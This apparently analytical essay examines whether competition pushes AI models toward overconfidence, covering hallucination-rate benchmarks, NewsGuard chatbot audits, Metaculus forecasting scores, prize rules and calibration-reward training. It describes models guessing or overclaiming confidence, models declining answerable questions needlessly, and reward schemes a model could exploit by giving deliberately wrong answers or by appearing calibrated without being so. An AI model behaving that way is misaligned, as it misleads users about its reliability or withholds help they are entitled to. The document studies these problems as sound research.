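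The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with the confidence threshold t set to 0.5, except that the prompt doesn't state the threshold. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure and one that answers when it is 30% sure could both be following the instructions.

A second measure shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the version introduced in October 2026, defines it as

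wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. "Guessing rate" is a more helpful name, because the figure is a share of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all its answers. However, it also includes wrong answers that the model had high confidence in.

In autumn 2026 the rate varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

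The next table gives the full breakdown for three of them. The figures for wrong and missing answers, and Opus 5.5's share of right answers, are calculated from the published figures. The last two columns show what the scores would be under larger penalties if the models gave the same answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | With t = 0.75 | With t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
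| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Each of the three ranks first under at least one scoring rule. Opus 5.5 leads on accuracy, Carbon on the net score and at t = 0.75, and Argon at t = 0.9. Opus 5.5 would probably do much better in the last two columns if the prompt included the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want penalties stated in the test instructions.

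A high guessing rate doesn't prove that a model is overconfident. A model that answers every question with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its guessing rate is 100% because all its failures are wrong answers. A model can also have a low rate without being good. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters.

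### Does guessing go with success?

If competition strongly favoured guessing, the leading models should all guess a lot. One way to check is to compare models' guessing rates with their places on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into a single ranking.

| Model | Index score | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
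| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Across these models, the correlation between index score and guessing rate is 0.57, but it falls to −0.13 without Argon. Six models from three companies are too few to establish a trend, but Carbon comes close to the top while seldom guessing. The index leader, Claude Fable 5.2, isn't in the table. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in October, at 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it guessed about two thirds of the time when it didn't have the right answer.

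The ranking also depends partly on how often models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing. If the not-guessing score is 100 minus the guessing rate, GPT-6.2 Astra could gain 2.4 index points, more than its lead over Carbon, by guessing as rarely as Carbon does without losing any right answers.

Some right answers would be lost, but these weights penalise guessing surprisingly heavily. If a model like Opus 5.5 answered ten more of every 1,000 questions and got eight of them right, its higher accuracy would add 0.08 points to its index score, but its higher guessing rate would subtract 0.09. This part of the index therefore gives its developer no reason to make it guess more, so the incentive must come from elsewhere, such as tests that give no credit for declining. The original Humanity's Last Exam was one of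 the nine tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, and a revised version makes up another 10% of the index.

Public votes don't clearly reward guessing either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 topped Artificial Analysis's ranking in April 2026 but admitted ignorance less often than its rivals, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. It came seventh for text in the Chatbot Arena's public votes, behind several Claude models. Many other traits affect those votes, so the result shows only that readiness to answer wasn't enough to put GPT-5.5 first.

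No one knows whether guessing helps sales. The two models that guess least were barely on the market when Artificial Analysis tested them, because Google was offering them only to selected users, at half price. Even if sales figures were available, differences in price, coding ability and the reach of each company's other products would probably hide any effect of guessing.

The variety does show that buyers have different models to choose between, which selection requires. It also counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which no company can stay competitive if its model admits ignorance. It is less informative about weaker versions, because a small monthly advantage for guessing would take a long time to drive out cautious models, and these models compete for only a few months before new ones replace them.

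Changes over time suggest that developers can reduce guessing quickly when they want to. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% (*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon on the older questions and attributes part of Google's rise up the index to lower hallucination. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

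These falls came after Kalai and colleagues published their argument and Artificial Analysis launched its test, so they fit the idea that changing how tests are scored changes the models. They don't prove it, since the companies may have had other reasons to reduce false answers. The decline has also not continued. On the October questions, Google's rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, whose accuracy was ten points higher, and OpenAI's rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's own article of the same name endorses their view that current tests set the wrong incentives.

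### Chatbots that stopped declining

AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, while the chatbots that people use can also search the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audits these chatbots by asking them about false claims in the news. It records whether each one repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table adds two audits from the months between, reported in NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

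| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Over the year, chatbots stopped declining to answer and repeated nearly twice as many falsehoods, but they also debunked more. Whether they improved depends on how much worse a falsehood is than no answer. A company that looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement, because their score under plain grading rose from 51 to 65. With a penalty for falsehoods, the score fell from 33 to 30 at t = 0.5 and from −3 to −40 at t = 0.75.

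Answering more questions accounts for only part of the rise in falsehoods from 18% to 35%. In August 2024, 26% of the answers chatbots gave were false. If they had answered every question with that error rate, falsehoods would have risen only to 26%. The claims they had declined to discuss may have been harder than the rest, which could explain some of the remaining nine points.

Web search is another likely cause. NewsGuard says that chatbots used to cite the date their training data ended, and now draw on a web that includes Russian disinformation sites built to mislead them. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, is the clearest case. The Decoder reports that it debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. It had not been refusing to answer before, so a greater willingness to answer can't explain the change.

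Search could also explain the drop in refusals without overconfidence, because a chatbot that can look up today's news no longer has to say that its information is out of date. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had added web access and updated chatbots to respond to more prompts, and that each change made them more useful for some questions. Competition may have prompted developers to make chatbots respond to more prompts, since users tend to dislike refusals, but the audits can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of web access.

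The year-on-year comparison is fragile too. The rate of false claims fell by eight points between June and July 2025, then rose by 15 points the next month. NewsGuard picks claims that are currently spreading, so some audits are probably harder than others, and the June audit had only 30 responses per chatbot. Refusals and falsehoods both fell between June and July, whereas over the year they moved in opposite directions.

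The audits also don't measure stated confidence. A chatbot that repeats a rumour but warns that it couldn't confirm it is less overconfident than one that repeats it as fact. The differences between products matter more to whether competition selects for overconfidence. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini about 17%, both well below the average of 35%, so developers in the same market, with the same web, had produced very different results.

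### The cost of caution, and the choice of what to publish

Penalties for wrong answers could produce models that decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other subjects, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Declining that often could drive users to a rival model that guesses.

A model can decline more often without giving fewer right answers, though. Two small models in the same benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, were both right 38.8% of the time. Llama declined much more often and gave false answers 30% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines also tell the user where to find reliable information, which would make an admission of ignorance more useful.

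*Know2Guess* (2026) measures needless caution by mixing questions that a model should answer with questions that it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined all of the questions it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered. Qwen3-8B was more cautious overall, but Qwen3.5-9B was much better at telling which questions it could answer.

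Kalai and colleagues' rule discourages needless refusals. When t is 0.75, a model that declines a question it has a 90% chance of getting right gives up an expected 0.6 points. But if models were ranked only by how rarely they guess, one could come first by declining every question.

The rule requires choosing a threshold, and no single value suits every use. At t = 0.75, a model should decline a question on which it is 60% sure. That would waste a useful guess in a pub quiz, but even 75% is far too low for a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake does in practice, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task. They settle for somewhat arbitrary but openly stated thresholds.

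Even a well-designed test affects competition only if buyers see its results, and companies decide which results to advertise. They can choose from three charts on AA-Omniscience alone. In October 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score. A company can truthfully advertise a model's accuracy even if the model guesses freely. The section headings of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promote professional work, computer use, code and cybersecurity, but none covers how often the models admit that they don't know.

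## Forecasting contests, where stated probabilities are scored

Most benchmarks don't score a model's stated confidence. In forecasting contests, entrants give a probability that is scored once the outcome is known, so misstating their confidence loses them points. Metaculus, a website that runs many of these contests, gives the same questions to people and to AI systems, which it calls bots. One question in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

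### How Metaculus scores a forecast

Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This log score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome), but it penalizes near-certain errors much more heavily. The worst Brier score is 1, while the log score has no lower limit. Metaculus therefore accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

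Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. The table's scores are rescaled so that a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100.

| Forecast | Average score to expect | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −34 | +99 | −564 |
| 90% | +21 | +85 | −232 |
| 80% (honest) | +28 | +68 | −132 |
| 70% | +24 | +48 | −74 |

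To rank forecasters, Metaculus uses the Peer score:

Peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the other forecasters)

Suppose everyone else says 95% and one forecaster says 99%. That forecaster gains 4 points if the event happens and loses 161 if it doesn't, so it takes 39 successes to make up for one failure. A forecaster's rank depends on the sum of these scores over all questions, and a skipped question scores zero.

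### Bots against professional forecasters

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The Cup is open to people and bots, and no AI had won it before. The order at the top was still changing late in the contest, since a bot was first and a human second on 20 August, according to the standings in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Luck matters a good deal because the Cup has only about fifty questions, as Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

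A comparison of teams depends less on one forecaster's luck. Each season, Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten bots that did well on other questions with those of ten professionals, its "Pros". Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros won by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The last column of the table converts each gap into probabilities, treating every question as yes-or-no.

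| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Pros' probability for the actual outcome when the bots gave it 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The best people still did better than any single bot, with four of the ten Pros ahead of every bot in the summer.

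In spring 2026 the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, yet the averages were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, as Metaculus reports. If the contest had counted questions won instead of points, the Pros would have won easily. Bolder forecasts by the Pros could produce this pattern, since a bold forecaster is usually a little closer and occasionally much further away. Something similar happened in the first season. The bots' five best results then came on questions where the Pros had said more than 89% or less than 11% and been wrong, according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*

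### Whether the bots are overconfident

A high rank doesn't establish that a bot is calibrated. The published evidence shows that the bots have been miscalibrated, but not whether they were overconfident or underconfident.

Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a test of Platt scaling, a standard correction that replaces each forecast p with p′:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p))

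The constants a and b come from past forecasts and outcomes. When a is zero, setting b to 0.7 turns a forecast of 90% into 82%, which corrects overconfidence, and setting b to 1.3 turns it into 95%, which corrects underconfidence. Applied to forecasts from the first half of 2025, the method improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. If it removed all the miscalibration, that gain equals the average squared difference between the forecast and the true chance. Its square root is about 0.13, so the bots' forecasts were typically off by about 13 percentage points. The direction of the error can't be worked out from the gain alone.

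On the five first-season questions where the bots did worst against the Pros, the bots gave probabilities of 70% to 75%, which are high but not extreme. The Pros gave much lower probabilities, and none of the events happened. These questions were picked because the bots did badly on them, so they can't establish a general bias.

Developers seem to worry about overconfidence. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 47% of the top 15 prize-winners said they set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts, compared with 29% of the lower half of prize-winners. Metaculus suggests that these limits help because one misread question, answered with near certainty, can erase a season's gains. Better developers may be more likely to use limits, so the survey doesn't prove that limits improve scores. Still, these developers had a reason to limit their bots' certainty, whereas Radzevick and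 Moore's human advisors became more and more certain as they competed for buyers.

### Contests that pay only the winner

Forecasters scored by a proper scoring rule can expect their best average score if they report the probabilities they believe, but a forecaster who only wants to come first may do better by exaggerating.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70%, and another exaggerates and says 100%. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The exaggerator's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. But the exaggerator scores better whenever the event happens, so they would win a single-prize contest between the two 70% of the time.

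A much smaller exaggeration would have worked just as well. A forecast of 71% also beats 70% whenever the event happens, and it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001 (0.01²), so even a tiny bonus for coming first would outweigh the loss. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, and finds that they should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

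Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance, both care only about winning, and ties split the prize. Each has a reason to state a slightly higher probability than the other, and they stop only when both say 100%. Their client then can't tell a 70% chance from a certainty. This is the confidence arms race that Moore and Bazerman describe, except that here a proper scoring rule applies.

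Forecasters may even state a more extreme probability than a rival they already consider overconfident. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and faces a rival who says 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects to win 20% of the time. Saying anything above 90% raises that to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

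Some contestants behave strategically. Witkowski and colleagues cite the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He modelled both the games and what other entrants were likely to submit, then searched for the forecasts most likely to win him one of the prizes, which went to the top five. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments of the time also gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities.

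### More questions and more rivals

Exaggeration works less well over many questions because luck averages out. The next table extends the example to contests in which every event independently has a 70% chance of happening and the forecaster with the better total Brier score wins. The honest forecaster always says 70%.

| Number of questions | Chance that a rival who always says 80% wins | Chance that a rival who always says 100% wins |
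|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 38% | 15% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 297 | 3% | Almost zero |

Someone who always says 100% gains 0.09 on the honest forecaster each time an event happens and loses 0.51 each time one doesn't, so they win only if more than 85% of the events happen. Someone who always says 80% needs only a little over 75%. Fifty questions, about as many as the Metaculus Cup has, are therefore enough to keep the forecaster who says 100% from winning, but not the one who says 80%. The longest contest in the table has as many questions as Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament.

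Having more rivals makes gambling more attractive. In van Veelen and Nowak's roulette example, gamblers lost money on average but took all the top places. The spring 2026 Cup had more than 1,100 human entrants. If many of them had gambled in different directions on the same fifty questions, one of them could easily have beaten every honest forecaster.

### Prize rules that reduce or remove the incentive

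The simplest remedy is to pay everyone according to their score. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposed paying forecasters their own score minus the average score of the others. Forecasters can't improve their expected payment by misreporting, because their forecast doesn't affect the others' scores. The Peer score has the same form, so a contest that paid a fixed sum per Peer point, and charged for negative points, would reward honesty.

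Metaculus considered something similar, with prizes proportional to total Peer scores. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that it rejected the idea because everyone would have received a very small share. Since 2024, a forecaster's share has been proportional to the square of their total, with nothing for negative totals. Doubling one's total therefore quadruples the prize. When Metaculus applied this rule to past tournaments, the top forecaster received 21% of the money on average, compared with 41% under the old rule.

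Squaring brings back some reward for gambling. If a forecaster averages μ points per question with a standard deviation of σ, the expected square of the total over n independent questions is

(nμ)² + nσ²

Exaggeration increases variability, which raises the second term, but the first term grows faster as questions are added. GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring 2026 bot tournament, averaged 19 points per question, and its published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 32. With those figures, variability would contribute 74% of the expected square on one question, 5% on 50 questions and 1% on the 288 that GreeneiBot2 answered. This is why Metaculus can call its rule "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. For a bot that averaged only 2 points with the same variability, however, the share after 288 questions would still be nearly half, so weak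 competitors have more to gain from exaggerating.

If there must be a single prize, removing the incentive requires a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Their solution gives forecaster i the prize with probability

f_i = 1/n + (1/n)(R_i − average R of the others)

where n is now the number of forecasters and R is 1 minus the Brier score. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with their relative accuracy. In the one-question example, the honest forecaster's overall chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.21) = 54.5%, up from 30% when the best score wins.

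The disadvantage is that the best forecaster often loses. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time. For contests with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains the best strategy, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as questions are added, though this can take many questions. Against a rival who always says 100%, the honest forecaster would win about 74% of the time after 50 questions and 94% after 300. Adding up Brier scores instead would give the honest forecaster a 99% chance after 50.

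### Markets that reward whoever ranks first

None of this research was on AI companies, so applying it to them is an inference. If most customers and investors choose whichever model ranks first, a developer has less reason to care about its model's average performance and more reason to take risks, such as overclaiming, that might put the model on top. Forecasting start-ups already compete for rank alone in the Metaculus Cup, where bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026).

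The number of outcomes that buyers compare corresponds to the number of questions in a contest. Someone who asks two chatbots a single question, and prefers the one more confident in the right answer, is running a one-question contest that favours exaggeration. A firm that logs the results of thousands of tasks is much harder to fool. It could also divide its work among several models according to their calibration scores, much as the lottery divides the chances of winning, so a small lead would not win a developer all the business.

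To do this, the firm would need a record like those from forecasting contests, which most chatbot use doesn't produce. Metaculus asks for numbers, defines in advance what will count as a yes, and publishes the scores. It also scores skipped questions as zero, so a bot can't rise in the rankings by answering only a few easy ones. But Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. When a chatbot tells someone that a headache is probably harmless, "probably" has no agreed value, and usually nobody records whether the answer was right.

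## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Unlike most questions users ask, many training questions have known answers, so a developer can score a model's stated confidence before release. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this by adding the Brier score to the reward in reinforcement learning. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

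### A reward for being right and for knowing it

The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of how sure it should be, and a probability q that the answer is right. It then earns

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows what it earns for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average | Average if only correctness counts |
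|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

In general, an answer with a chance p of being right and a stated confidence q receives an average reward of p² − (p − q)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by honestly stating p. The first term rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward depends only on correctness, the average is p whatever confidence the model states. Training then doesn't constrain stated confidence, and a model that habitually claims 100% can keep doing so.

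The Brier penalty alone would favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that honestly states 60% confidence loses 0.24 on average, but it loses nothing if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0%. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models might exploit earlier methods in this way, because those methods rewarded only calibration. If a correct answer also earns a point, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the deliberately wrong one earns 0.

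Even with the point for correctness, the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses would favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest 60% answer, which would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties have a limit, provided that correctness carries enough weight.

Calibration rewards don't teach a model to decline to answer. If the model accurately states its probability p of being right, guessing earns an average reward of p², which is never negative.

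### What changed in the experiments

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions it had not been trained on, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

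| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration rewards | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. Its AUC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would produce the same figures. The model trained with calibration rewards had an AUC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the unfamiliar tasks, so it had done more than lower its confidence in every answer by the same amount. It tended to be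 more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

The model trained only for correctness already had some of the information it needed to state calibrated confidence. On HotpotQA, the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.72, although they were far too high on average. The model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, before it wrote the final answer.

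The comparison with correctness-only training slightly favours the new method, because the correctness-only model was never trained to state its confidence. Adding a second model to estimate confidence makes the comparison tougher. Calibration rewards still did better, by 0.04 on HotpotQA and 0.03 elsewhere, and required only one model.

On maths problems, calibration rewards cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy barely changed (72.7%, compared with 72.9%). Showing the model 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis first improved calibration further, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% the model scored before any of this training.

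A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The model was overconfident on these tasks, and when it gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

Results from 2026 conflict on whether improving calibration lowers accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B for correctness alone and found that the model's overconfidence on competition maths rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Existing methods for reducing overconfidence improved calibration but lowered accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that AUC got steadily worse as ordinary training made models more accurate. Its method trains for accuracy and AUC together, and improved both in maths models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model the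 size of a leading commercial chatbot.

### Matching words to internal confidence

Most users read sentences, not probabilities. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether models' wording matches their internal confidence, a property they call faithfulness. For an answer that makes N claims, they measure it as

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |d_n − c_n|

Here d_n is another model's rating of how decisive the wording of claim n sounds. The internal confidence c_n comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times and checking how consistently the new answers support the claim. Suppose an answer states flatly that a bridge opened in 1932, which 60% of the new answers support, and adds that it "possibly" has five arches, which 50% support. If the flat claim scores 1 for decisiveness and the hedged one 0.5, F is 1 − (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.8.

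The 16 models in the study largely failed to match their wording to their internal confidence. The researchers gave the models a standing instruction to reflect on how sure they were and to include that in their answers. This raised faithfulness by up to 61% without any training. Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time, but the paper describes the alternative both as the model's original answers and as answers written under a simple instruction to express uncertainty. If the second description is correct, the judges were comparing two kinds of hedged answer, and their choice doesn't show that people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

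Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to do the same thing in two stages. In the first, the model attaches a number to every sentence and earns more when the numbers match its internal confidence, with smaller rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration. It also predicts what share of its numbers will match. The researchers score this prediction with

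Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Training gives more weight to answers with a higher Z among those whose numbers match better than average. This weighting improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning while maintaining accuracy. In the second stage, another model turns the numbers into hedges that suit the reader and the subject. Human evaluators preferred these hedges to those of the strongest existing method an average of 96% of the time for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

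Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem with their wording, though many users read the reasoning as a sign of careful thought. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the reasoning steps that seven models wrote out. QwQ-32B solved 87% of a set of olympiad maths problems but only 11% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, while the decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. Training models to reason did not make their wording more faithful to their confidence, and instructions that had helped other models mostly failed with these.

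Gani and colleagues also found that whether a model sounds too cautious or too sure depends on how its internal confidence is measured. On the maths problems, a small DeepSeek model's wording scored 0.83 for decisiveness. Its internal confidence was 0.91 when measured by word probabilities, 0.76 by internal activations and 0.73 by repeated sampling. Its wording was therefore too cautious by the first measure and too sure by the other two.

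A model's internal confidence can affect whether it answers a question, so it is more than an artefact of measurement. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers directly altered the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Strengthening the model's confidence signal made it decline fewer questions, and weakening the signal made it decline more.

Wording that faithfully reflects a model's internal confidence can still mislead users. If a model is 95% sure internally but right 70% of the time, "almost certainly" describes its confidence faithfully but overstates its accuracy by about 25 points. Post-training tends to inflate internal confidence, so a developer who fixes only the wording will pass that inflation on to users. Conversely, *MetaFaith* found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful.

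### Missing answers and misleading averages

Calibration rewards need a known answer for every training question. Nobody can mark "you should take the job" as right or wrong, so these rewards can't be applied directly to such advice. A model might apply what it learned from factual questions to advice, but Damani and colleagues' experiments didn't test this, because even their unfamiliar tasks had checkable answers.

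Long answers cause a different problem. Two attempts at a biography will contain different facts, so most of the difference in their Brier rewards comes from which facts the model included rather than how well it judged them. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this makes the training signal weak and unstable. Its method corrects the confidence attached to each claim in a single answer, then trains the model to prefer the corrected version to the original. The content stays the same, so the model learns only from the change in confidence, but the method still requires someone to establish which claims are true.

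Good average calibration can also hide overconfidence on one subject. Suppose an assistant states 70% confidence in every answer, and correctly answers 90% of cooking questions and 50% of questions about drug interactions. If it gets equal numbers of each, its measured calibration error is zero. But for a user who asks only about drug interactions, its stated confidence is 20 points too high.

The reward is higher when the assistant distinguishes between the two subjects. In this example, it would earn an average of 0.49 by stating 70% throughout and 0.53 by stating 90% for one subject and 50% for the other. But this helps only if the training questions cover both subjects. Calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests how poorly calibrated a model can be on subjects its training didn't cover.

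### Whether preference training would undo the gain

Damani and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, whereas developers usually also train commercial chatbots on human preferences. No published experiment appears to have applied preference training after calibration rewards, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain.

Preference training may make a model less calibrated. Leng and colleagues found that training with an uncorrected reward model made stated confidence less accurate on most of their question sets. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that preference training, even with an added calibration term, gives a model an incentive to appear calibrated rather than be calibrated. It acknowledges that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can limit the damage if the starting model is calibrated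 and the penalty is strong enough.

A simplified calculation suggests that the order of training matters. Suppose raters' liking for confidence adds bq to the calibration reward. The average reward is then

p² − (p − q)² + bq

which is highest at q = p + b/2. With b at 0.2, the model states 70% when its true chance is 60%. Halving the weight on the raters' preference halves the overclaim to five points. When the two rewards operate together, a mild taste for confidence therefore produces only mild overconfidence. If preference training comes later and includes no calibration term, the drift penalty is the only thing holding stated confidence down.

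A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether calibration rewards work best before, during or after preference training. Researchers would give copies of one model the rewards at different stages and compare their calibration on new questions. One group's preference training should use a reward model corrected for bias, to separate the effect of that bias from the effect of further training.

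### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Both companies say in writing that their models should be honest about uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and that it "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". This quoted standard is one of faithfulness. The same passage also asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official bodies.

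The document also rules out excessive hedging. It calls deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty. One of its reasons for high standards of honesty resembles an argument about competition. Claude talks to so many people that a small dishonesty that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

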